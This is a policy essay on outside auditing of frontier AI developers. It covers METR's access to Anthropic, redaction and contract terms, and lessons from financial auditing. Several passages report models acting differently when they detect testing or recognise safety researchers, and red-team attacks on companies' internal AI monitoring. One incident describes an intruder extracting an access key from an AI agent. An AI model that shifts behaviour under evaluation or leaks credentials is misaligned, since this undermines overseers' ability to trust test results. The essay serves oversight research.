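The figure in the second row comes from METR's tests of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* puts the result at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and reports that METR had reached the limits of its method. A model that can do two days' work might well replace some researchers. But the tests can't show how often Anthropic's staff hand over such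 work, or whether a shortage of computing power would slow the company anyway.

Model access is more useful as a check on a company's documents. In February 2026 Anthropic had largely run out of tests that were hard enough, so it relied mainly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The survey covered 16 people, according to METR's updated review. METR's own tests supported the conclusion that risk was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

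Someone who can read the internal risk report can see how unsure the company is, but still depends on the evidence the company chose to include. The third row may make this kind of access look slightly better than it is. METR calculated the 1.97 from the private report, but it also had extensive other data when it judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold.

No outsider has published a full assessment of this threshold based on the employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October. The closest case is METR's longer study, most of which came before the announcement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power used in training, staffing figures and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. For this one question, the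 work resembles a level 2 audit.

That evidence let METR rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, which a reader of the risk report could not do. This matters because the threshold requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, AI able to improve itself without human help could be less than a year away. Readers can't check that inference because they can't see most of the underlying evidence.

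Even so, the estimate depended heavily on the method. Lorica notes that it fell from about 2 to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies in the comparison. METR also writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. More access would not have removed this uncertainty, since Anthropic's researchers presumably had all the access they needed.

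The best use of deep access may therefore be to improve the clause. Nobody reading the policy alone would know to ask whether the comparison should include other companies' models, but the answer can determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. An evaluator who had worked through the data could recommend one measure and explain what each alternative would have shown. Anthropic could then commit to a measure before it knows which one would suit it.

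### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the broadest example so far of several companies opening themselves to one evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the access unprecedented. The process went roughly as follows:

1. METR negotiated agreements with the companies, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026).
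2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR ran its own tests. It combined the results with public research and with the findings of a separate exercise, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems.
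4. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a single public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for notice and not for approval.

The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed companies, not individual models, so it didn't have to wait for a release, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. This approach suits safety frameworks quite well because they are company policies, and an evaluator who sees four companies in the same month can learn which practices are normal and which exist at only one of them. METR tried not to invite public comparisons between the companies, but its staff could still use what they had learned when giving advice, as far as their agreements allowed.

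The terms also let a company leave the pilot unannounced, for any reason, until it approved the disclosure of its information. This is a serious weakness because readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that it allowed unannounced exits because it needed good relationships with companies. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must show the assessor.

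The pilot gave METR much better access to models and documents than to decisions. A company may not make any important changes to its framework in four weeks, so an evaluator who stays longer is more likely to be there when it makes one.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

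The access, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, began with six METR staff. They received company hardware and a workspace, and could use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), though it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

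"Employee-like" access has limits. Employees' access varies at any large company, and Anthropic chose its risk-assessment team as the comparison. If that team can't see something, such as a board discussion, METR probably can't either. Lorica also notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models during its 11-week study, although it did see data about those models. The access also doesn't cover all of METR's work. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's misalignment section without it. Their review appeared five days after the announcement, but they had agreed to do it earlier.

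As written, Anthropic's terms come close to the requests in the open letter from a month earlier. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions to protect customers and other third parties. It also wants companies to embed several organisations with different expertise. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

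The main gap in the evaluators' influence over the framework is their role, which Amodei describes entirely as checking. An evaluator with a company laptop might come across a draft amendment and have a useful opinion on it, but the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require anyone to ask for that opinion. Anthropic could close the gap with little effort by sending the embedded team every proposed amendment two weeks before the board votes. That would probably be enough time for most changes, because the team would already know the evidence.

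Gyges points out that METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Working alongside the company's staff every day may also make evaluators more reluctant to criticise them.

### Too few people with the right skills

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that access is useless without staff time and matching expertise. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

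METR's workload supports the complaint. In just over six weeks from 22 September, it published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, its study of research acceleration and the results of its attack on OpenAI's monitoring. Its president also submitted written testimony to the Senate. Even with access to almost everything a risk team can open, six people will read only a small part of it.

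The main constraint on audits is a shortage of people who understand frontier models well enough to notice when a test is misleading. Many of them work for the developers or own shares in them, and Brundage and colleagues think a lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company under audit. Money is less of a constraint. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which could in principle pay for about 70 level 2 audits at roughly $1 million each, although METR also plans to spend it on research and incident investigations.

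Auditors also need expertise in the question they are judging. METR specialises in autonomous AI and loss of control, so its staff are well placed to judge the research threshold, but not to decide whether an undergraduate science degree is the right cut-off in a threshold for biological weapons. That decision takes someone who knows what stops novices in a laboratory. This person would need access to the model without its safeguards, the full results of any trials with novices, and a conversation with whoever designed those trials, but wouldn't need to be based at the company for a year.

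Access terms can therefore help a lot with the problem, though they can't create experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor coordinate specialist subcontractors, which works only if the developer lets the specialists see what the lead auditor sees. The developer should also supply enough computing power, technical help with its tools, and prompt responses to questions and requests, since waiting three weeks for a log file would use up most of a short engagement.

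AI could help scarce staff do more. Brundage and colleagues mention AI-written summaries as a way to share material too sensitive to hand over, and embedded evaluators could presumably use a company's models to search its logs. But if the model searching the logs is also the one being assessed, someone would have to check a sample of its work by hand or with an unrelated model.

Chiodo is right that a company can grant impressive access and get little from it, but "useless" is too strong. In METR's review of the 2025 pilot report, which involved less access than the embedded team now has, one question led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained its models. A few people who know what to ask can achieve a lot, but not cover a whole company, so an audit report should list the areas nobody had time to examine.

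### Models that recognise who is asking

Another objection is that a model may behave differently when an evaluator is using it. When Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for deception in 2025, the model deceived less often than earlier ones, but Apollo couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model detected that it was being tested (Fortune, 2025).

In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a related study with the research group Transluce on whether models respond to the user's identity. They tested Claude with 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already gives the model a logged-in user's e-mail address. The researchers supplied an address this way and added a short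 file with the person's name and job.

Claude then did four kinds of task in which the user's identity should not have mattered. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful. Claude completed 100 items per task for each identity.

On average the effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. All these differences were highly statistically significant. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

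The shifts were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the ordinary users' results. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It showed Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI, 14 points more suspicion than it showed ordinary users and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. AI safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but held eight of the top ten places in the overall ranking.

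The pattern extended beyond Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. With her, 22 of the models were less confident, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin. In a full run on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places, but Askell ranked 45th. An evaluator therefore can't solve the problem by avoiding a few famous names.

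These results don't show that any company's safety tests are wrong. The researchers did not test dangerous capabilities, and a model's confidence about how it would behave is not the same as its behaviour. An average shift of 1.4 points would rarely move a model across a threshold. But a change of 13 points in how often a model gives real help could matter in a test of how much it could help a novice make a weapon, and the people who run such tests are often AI safety researchers.

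Employee-like access could make the problem worse. The model may treat an embedded evaluator who logs in with a company address as a member of staff, and many of the 24 models also responded to invented people with Anthropic addresses, though less consistently than to Askell. The simplest remedy is to control what information about the user reaches the model. Evaluators can run the same test under dozens of ordinary identities, with the same tools and prompts that real users have, if the developer lets them set up the accounts.

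Reading the model's reasoning is of limited help. In the main experiments, a second AI model checked 14,066 trials and found that the reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of them and being in a test in 1.5%. The researchers had only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, so an evaluator with the raw reasoning might find more. But such mentions have become rarer in most newer models, while the shifts in behaviour have continued.

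Evaluators would learn more from two deeper kinds of access. With samples of real conversations, stripped of customers' personal details, they could check whether the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. With the model's weights, researchers could look for internal activity that tracks who the user is, suppress it, and see whether the answers change. If they did, the evaluator could recommend that the framework require testing each dangerous ability under several user identities and comparing the most worrying result with the threshold.

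## Confidentiality, redaction and the right to publish

An evaluator who recommends testing models under several user identities will want to publish the results that prompted the advice, and the developer may object. Developers have sound reasons to keep some of what an auditor sees unpublished. But publication would do different kinds of harm in different cases, and a contract that makes everything confidential will usually hide more than it needs to.

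### What developers want to protect

Trade secrets cause most of the disputes. Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. This information is mainly useful to competitors, so a company could show it to a regulator at little risk, provided the regulator kept it safe. Trade secrets also go out of date, so a suitable rule would have each redaction expire, perhaps after a year. The company would then have to release the passage or explain why it was still sensitive.

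Details of a security weakness are dangerous until someone fixes it, so a short delay in publishing them is usually enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of their attack on OpenAI's monitoring, describing the system as it stood on and before 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. The delay needs a fixed limit, or a company could keep a finding secret by never fixing the flaw.

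Hazardous knowledge needs stricter protection. If a model gives a tester working instructions for growing a pathogen, nobody can patch the instructions, and they will be just as dangerous in five years. An evaluator should publish the score and permanently withhold the model's answers. This hardly limits the debate about frameworks, because someone arguing over a weapons threshold needs to know how much the model helped a novice, not how to grow the pathogen.

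Legal privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers. In American law, a company that shows privileged material to an outsider can lose the right to withhold it from an opponent in court, even if the outsider has promised to keep it secret. Redacting the published report wouldn't prevent this, because the company has already disclosed the material to the auditor. The company should instead give the auditor the underlying facts, such as logs and test results, which privilege generally doesn't cover, and withhold the legal advice. The auditor could ask for a list of the withheld documents with their dates and subjects, as courts do, to stop the company from hiding safety reviews by sending them through its lawyers.

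Some material belongs in two of these categories. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster competitors might take Anthropic's customers and might also bring dangerous AI closer. Readers can't tell which concern mattered more, or whether every redaction involved both. Faisal (2026) writes in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that the British parliamentary committee had asked for either the full study or an explanation of each redaction. White gave one explanation for all of them. Labelling each redaction with the kind of secret it protects would have given the committee much more information without revealing the contents.

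### Five contract terms

METR calculated an acceleration figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private risk report and then published the figure. This case is a convenient test of the terms an auditor might sign.

| Term | What it allows | What could have happened to the 1.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure | The auditor may pass on confidential information only with the company's permission | METR would have had to ask before printing it |
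| Accuracy review | The company reads a draft and points out errors, but the auditor decides what to change | Anthropic could have disputed the calculation, and METR could have kept it |
| Redaction right | The company removes confidential material from the report | Anthropic could have deleted the figure and left METR's conclusion |
| Veto | The company stops publication | Readers would not have seen the review at all |
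| Right to disclose redactions | The auditor may say that the company removed something, and whether it mattered | METR could have said that its conclusion depended on a figure Anthropic had deleted |

Most contracts will combine several of these terms. Non-disclosure is the starting point, since no company would open its files without it, and the other terms specify what the auditor may publish despite it.

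Accuracy review does the least harm and often improves a report, because the company's engineers can spot a misread chart. But the company can also use it to press an auditor to soften the wording. A company that can't remove "plausibly crossed the threshold" may ask for "could not rule out crossing the threshold", and an auditor who wants to be invited back may agree. Auditors can protect themselves by publishing a short account of what changed after the company saw the draft.

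How much a company can hide through redaction depends on who defines "confidential". In the November study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. EconoTimes reports that under the terms for METR's embedded team, Anthropic can require redactions only within predefined categories, but also decides whether something falls within them. If one of those categories is as broad as commercial sensitivity, the limit will hardly constrain the company. An arbitrator whom both sides trust could settle disputed passages, and would probably need only a day or two for each report.

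Every auditor should insist on the right to disclose that information was redacted, since doing so reveals almost none of the developer's secrets. In its report on four companies last spring, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted further information that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore assume that the published evidence is roughly what METR relied on. Without that statement, they would have had to guess whether each company had redacted something important.

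### METR's terms with Anthropic

METR published its approach to risk assessment in October 2026, which includes its right to disclose redactions. METR's actual terms with Anthropic have varied a good deal, even within a few months.

| Work | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Could review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card |
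| Review of the misalignment section, October | Could veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic did neither |
| Study of research acceleration, November | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Embedded team, from October | Can redact within predefined categories, with no veto | The team has not yet published a full assessment |

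The September terms gave METR the least control over its wording, although METR could have refused to sign off. They suit a short summary in a company's document better than a critique of that company's framework.

Jurkovic and colleagues state at the top of the October review that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. After hearing from the company, they made minor changes that clarified the wording and improved some of the methodology, but they didn't change any conclusions. They expect different terms to govern future work.

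The veto could have done harm even though Anthropic didn't use it, because an evaluator who knows about a veto may soften a criticism before the company asks for anything. Readers see only the reviews that weren't vetoed, so published reviews can't show how often companies use this power. Disclosing the veto was the most useful thing Jurkovic and colleagues could do, but if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers wouldn't have seen the disclosure either.

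The November study was far larger. According to Bot Mutiny, METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which comes to about 28 weeks of one person's work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes the access to internal data as unprecedented. The data included measurements from different kinds of training, the computing power used in each, and forecasts for a future model.

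According to Brinsa, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic kept control of the evidence. METR could therefore publish its main judgements about the pace of progress and AI's part in it, along with the benchmark trend. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

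The estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the most serious loss for anyone trying to improve Anthropic's research threshold. Outsiders could have used them to check directly whether Anthropic's algorithms were improving fast enough to double the overall pace of progress. Instead, they have to rely on benchmark scores, which depend on how hard the questions are and how closely a company has trained its models to answer them.

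The details of bottlenecks also matter because they affect where an early-warning threshold should be set. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, and if that is right, the threshold should be set well before a doubling. But a sceptic can't fully learn from the published study which obstacles METR considered and why it dismissed them.

METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa). It had the right to disclose redactions, but some passages were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. METR says its descriptions nevertheless cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

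Readers tend to fill such gaps with their own expectations. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who thinks the acceleration is exaggerated could just as easily imagine that the redacted evidence contains reasons for doubt.

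A company can also keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know this only because METR mentioned it. The right to disclose should therefore cover refused requests and abandoned questions as well as deleted text. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so some evaluators may not use such a right fully.

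Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which it had the power to veto, but a great deal from the November study, which it could only redact. This is probably because the October review was fairly light and concerned the strength of arguments in a risk report, while the November study contained measurements that a competitor would pay for. Better contract terms can ensure that readers know how much is missing, but they don't make the evidence less valuable to a rival.

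### Does secrecy defeat outside input?

Private advice can remain useful to a developer even when much is redacted from the public version, because the developer already has the evidence and needs only the auditor's reading of it. When METR asked in 2025 about pressure on a model's written reasoning, Anthropic corrected its account before either had published anything. For its updated review of the February 2026 report, METR read a private supplement that included an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic could check every criticism against those documents, regardless of how much the public saw.

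Confidentiality becomes a problem when the developer rejects an auditor's advice. Suppose METR used the estimates of algorithmic progress to argue that Anthropic's early-warning threshold should be one and a half times the old pace, and Anthropic replied that the estimates were too noisy to support this. Other scientists could normally check who was right, but here they would not have seen the estimates, and most would sensibly decline to take a side. Anthropic could then leave the threshold unchanged with almost no damage to its reputation.

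A strong conclusion can still attract plenty of attention and some public pressure even when most of the evidence is missing. The British committee wrote to Anthropic 22 days after METR published. Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the full study and whatever else Anthropic knows, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion of a subpoena. Cotra used the public version to argue that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

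But much of that attention went into trying to get the evidence. In his letter of 4 December, Byrne asks for a document, not a change to Anthropic's safety framework. That is understandable, since a committee that hasn't seen METR's reasons can hardly tell the company which baseline to use. Redaction shifted the argument from what the rule should require to who may read the report, and a company can spend months arguing about who may read a report without changing its rule.

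Anthropic's defenders can reply that the realistic alternative was no study. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but still thought the study worth having. The defenders are probably right about a first study of this kind. Their argument is weaker for later studies, because a company that gets credit for openness however much it redacts has no reason to redact less next time.

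Cotra proposes a more demanding standard. Outside scientists have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, she argues, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. She thinks the investigation of the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to meeting this standard. The investigators published an appendix on their methods, though not their prompts or code, and she believes a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as hers. The November study falls well short of the standard.

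The two studies probably differ because logs of misbehaving agents reveal less about how to build a better model than measurements of research progress do. This is a problem for thresholds on automated research, because evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research is also evidence of how the company got faster. The developer therefore has the strongest commercial reason to withhold that evidence when outsiders most need to see it.

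### Showing the full report to fewer people

Between publishing everything and publishing only conclusions, a developer could give the full report to a small group, most easily its own board. Anthropic's directors approve changes to the framework and can already see the company's secrets, so an unredacted report would reach the people who decide without any new risk of secrets reaching competitors. The auditor should deliver it to them directly, before the vote, because managers who summarise a critical report may leave out the worst of it. Nuclear operators use confidential peer reviews in a somewhat similar way. If the directors ignore the advice, however, nobody outside will know.

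A regulator or legislature is further from the company. Byrne makes a good case for giving his committee a confidential copy, since commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish material but doesn't rule out sharing it confidentially with people who are scrutinising the company. Anthropic's stated worry concerns other AI developers, so it doesn't apply to a committee of MPs. Anthropic has until 11 December to answer.

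Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks. A committee has many members and staff, and a single remark at a public hearing could make a confidential figure permanently public. MPs would also need expert help to interpret measurements that Anthropic's own researchers found hard to combine. Britain's AI Security Institute would be a more suitable reader. It already works with Anthropic on model safety and security, and it could tell the committee whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. But it also funds METR, so the committee might want someone else to read the report as well.

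That person could be a second cleared reader, a specialist who is independent of both the company and the first auditor, reads everything and publishes a short opinion. METR has done something like this for Anthropic's reports. For its 2025 review, METR received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the redactions Anthropic made for the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of that report with five passages that the public one lacks. No one has publicly done the same for METR's November study, where far more was missing.

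A second reader could check whether the conclusions follow from the full evidence and whether each redaction fits the reason the company gave for it. Each check should take far less time than the 28 person-weeks METR spent on the original work. But the second reader would see only what the company had shown the first. If Anthropic had given METR an unrepresentative set of measurements, the second reader would probably make the same mistake as METR.

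The last possibility is to publish recommendations without the evidence. This works well for advice about how a rule is written, such as naming a baseline period or saying how likely a doubling must be before it counts, because anyone can see from the policy itself why the change would help. But a numerical recommendation, such as lowering a threshold from 2 to 1.5, is hard to defend if the auditor can't say what happens at 1.5. Some recommendations also reveal secrets on their own. If an auditor advises a company to start monitoring a particular system, attackers learn that nobody is watching it.

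These options work better together. For a recommendation on the research threshold, the arrangement might look like this:

| Reader | What they receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The board | The full report, before it votes | Change the threshold |
| A regulator | The full report, in confidence | Question the company, or propose a rule for every developer |
| A second cleared reader | The full report and the evidence behind it | Publish an opinion on the conclusions and the redactions |
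| The public | The recommendation, the company's answer, and a reason for each redaction | Judge whether the answer addresses the advice |

If heavily redacted studies had a second reader, the company would give up no secrets to competitors unless someone leaked them, and it could no longer reject advice by citing evidence that only it and its auditor had seen. The public would still have to trust somebody, but they could compare two independent opinions. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims by 15 December to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence. A second reader would fit into that proposal.

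### Whether auditors can keep secrets

Each additional reader could leak information, so developers will share more with auditors who can show that they handle secrets well. METR has published more than most about how it does this. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover funding, policy work and relationships with developers, as well as access to unreleased models. Staff put the level at the start of document titles and chat channel names, so nobody has to remember it.

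When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is, and call its maker the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can see its answers. They also work from a secret copy of METR's software, so colleagues can't learn about the model from changes to the code.

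METR trains new staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses. It warns them about risks that are easy to overlook, such as a calendar entry appearing on the screen outside a meeting room, or a researcher giving away inside knowledge by betting on a public prediction market. Even saying that METR does *not* have access to a model is a leak, because anyone who asks about enough models can work out by elimination which ones it can access.

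Outside security experts review METR's defences, and METR conducts security tests and audits at least once a year. It is also certified under SOC 2 Type I, a common standard for companies that handle other people's data. Type I covers whether an organisation had suitable controls on a particular date. A Type II report would reassure developers more because it covers whether the controls worked over several months.

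METR described these measures in February 2026, and at the end of August it disclosed two incidents in which attackers had tested them (METR, 2026). In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. The app, which the researcher had built with AI, had a flaw that silently switched off the login and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An intruder asked one of the agents for its access key and got it. Over three weeks, the intruder used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR.

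METR was slow to notice the theft, partly because its evaluations normally use enormous amounts of computing and produce strange errors. It also received no bill that would have alerted it, and it couldn't cap spending on the stolen key. But METR had kept its projects separate, so the researcher had no access to sensitive material and the key worked only for models that were already public.

The second incident, in May, is more worrying. METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally made a database of unpublished results accessible through its public website. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive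 data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

The hackers had probed the same part of the site in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw, and it believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. Still, the six confidentiality levels protect information only if staff file it correctly, and in this case an outsider noticed the error before METR did.

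METR responded by hiring a security lead, moving its public services onto separate systems and monitoring for unusual use of its keys. It also had several of the AI companies it works with review its account of the incidents for accuracy, and made minor changes to the wording. A developer choosing an auditor should probably give METR some credit for publishing the account, since an auditor that reports no incidents may have better security or may not have looked for any.

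Auditors can reduce the risk by leaving the most sensitive material with the company, so that an attacker who breaks into their systems finds less to steal. METR's embedded team works on Anthropic's hardware, and Illinois will let companies require auditors to read documents on company premises. But the company can then see which files the auditor opens and can cut off access during a dispute. An auditor working this way should at least keep its own list of what it has read and its own copy of its conclusions.

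Strict secrecy inside an audit organisation also limits its advice. If only the people evaluating a model may know the results, colleagues who specialise in safety frameworks can't use them, and an auditor with several clients can't easily apply what it learned at one to another. METR lets its staff say publicly that a company's framework lacks a component METR recommends, as long as they rely only on public information, but asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. To draw on more than public information, an auditor hired by several of the six companies would need each client's permission for at least one senior person to read material from all the projects.

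## What financial auditing shows

Accounting firms work for many competing companies, keep each one's secrets and still publish a judgement on each every year. They also influence how their clients operate, although American law forbids them to design a client's internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its published accounts. A listed company writes those controls itself, and the auditor's influence comes mainly from what it has to publish if they aren't good enough.

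Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess the company's controls every year and publish its conclusion. At larger companies, an independent auditor must also give an opinion. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that writes the standards for these audits and inspects audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the PCAOB.

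### How an audit of controls works

Suppose a software company requires a finance manager to check every sales contract worth more than $5 million before anyone records the revenue. It also signs about 300 contracts a year worth $4 million each, and nobody checks those. An error of $20 million in the accounts would be material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the audit would go roughly as follows:

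1. The auditor starts with the accounts as a whole and works down to places where a material error could plausibly occur, such as revenue.
2. It follows one contract from signature to the accounts, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff, and asks people along the way what they do.
3. It tests the control's design by asking whether competent staff who followed it exactly would prevent or detect a material error. Here they might not, because five false contracts of $4 million add up to $20 million and none would reach the manager.
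4. It tests whether the control operates as designed, for example by repeating the manager's check on a sample of the larger contracts.
5. It grades any deficiency by how likely the company is to miss an error and how large the error could be.
6. It reports the deficiency in writing inside the company.
7. It publishes an opinion on whether the controls were effective on the last day of the financial year.

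The PCAOB ranks the evidence an auditor can use about a control, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the check. Asking staff is never enough alone. METR's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, so a financial auditor would probably put most weight on the few tests METR ran itself. Auditors must also vary their tests from year to year, which makes it harder for a company to prepare only for the tests it expects.

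Testing the design amounts to an adequacy review. Even if the company in the example followed its rule perfectly, the auditor can still find that the $5 million threshold is too high. Anthropic's annual outside review doesn't assess adequacy.

The auditor uses three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | Staff doing their normal work could not prevent or detect errors in time | Management, in writing; the auditor tells the audit committee that it has done this |
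| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those overseeing the accounts to know | The audit committee, in writing |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the company will miss a material error | Management and the audit committee, in writing, and then the public |

The audit committee is the part of the board that oversees the accounts. An auditor who thinks the committee is doing its job badly has to tell the full board in writing.

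Auditors grade a deficiency by what could go wrong, even if nothing has. The auditor could find a material weakness in the sales control even if every $4 million contract was genuine. Several small deficiencies affecting the same account can also add up to a material weakness. But a second control, such as software that matches each contract to the customer's payments, can lower the grade if it is precise enough to catch a material error. An AI auditor could grade the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers the same way, by asking how much harm someone could have done during the gap and whether another safeguard would have stopped them. The auditor would not have to show that anyone had tried.

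### How the auditor gets a control changed

A single material weakness requires the auditor to issue an adverse opinion, a public finding that the company's controls were not effective. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) doesn't allow the auditor to soften this by saying that controls were effective "except for" one weakness, or by using words such as "adequate". If management's report leaves the weakness out, the auditor must describe it and its actual and possible effects on the accounts.

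The company has until the end of its financial year to avoid an adverse opinion. If the auditor raises the problem in August and the company fixes it in September, the auditor has three months to test the new control before a December year end. If it works, the auditor can give a clean opinion without testing the old control for that purpose. Investors may never learn of the problem. Much of an auditor's influence is therefore invisible from outside, and counting adverse opinions would understate it.

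The company, not the auditor, chooses the repair. It could lower its threshold to $1 million, have someone check a sample of smaller contracts, or buy the matching software. To keep the two roles separate, the PCAOB requires management to confirm in writing that it didn't use the auditor's tests as part of the basis for its own assessment, and it doesn't count the auditor's work as one of the company's controls.

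AI developers use outsiders' tests this way. The testers often have skills the company lacks, so a complete ban would probably make models less safe. But a developer that relies on its auditor to catch dangerous abilities has no safeguard when the auditor is busy elsewhere. The developer could hire one evaluator to supply tests and another to audit how it uses them.

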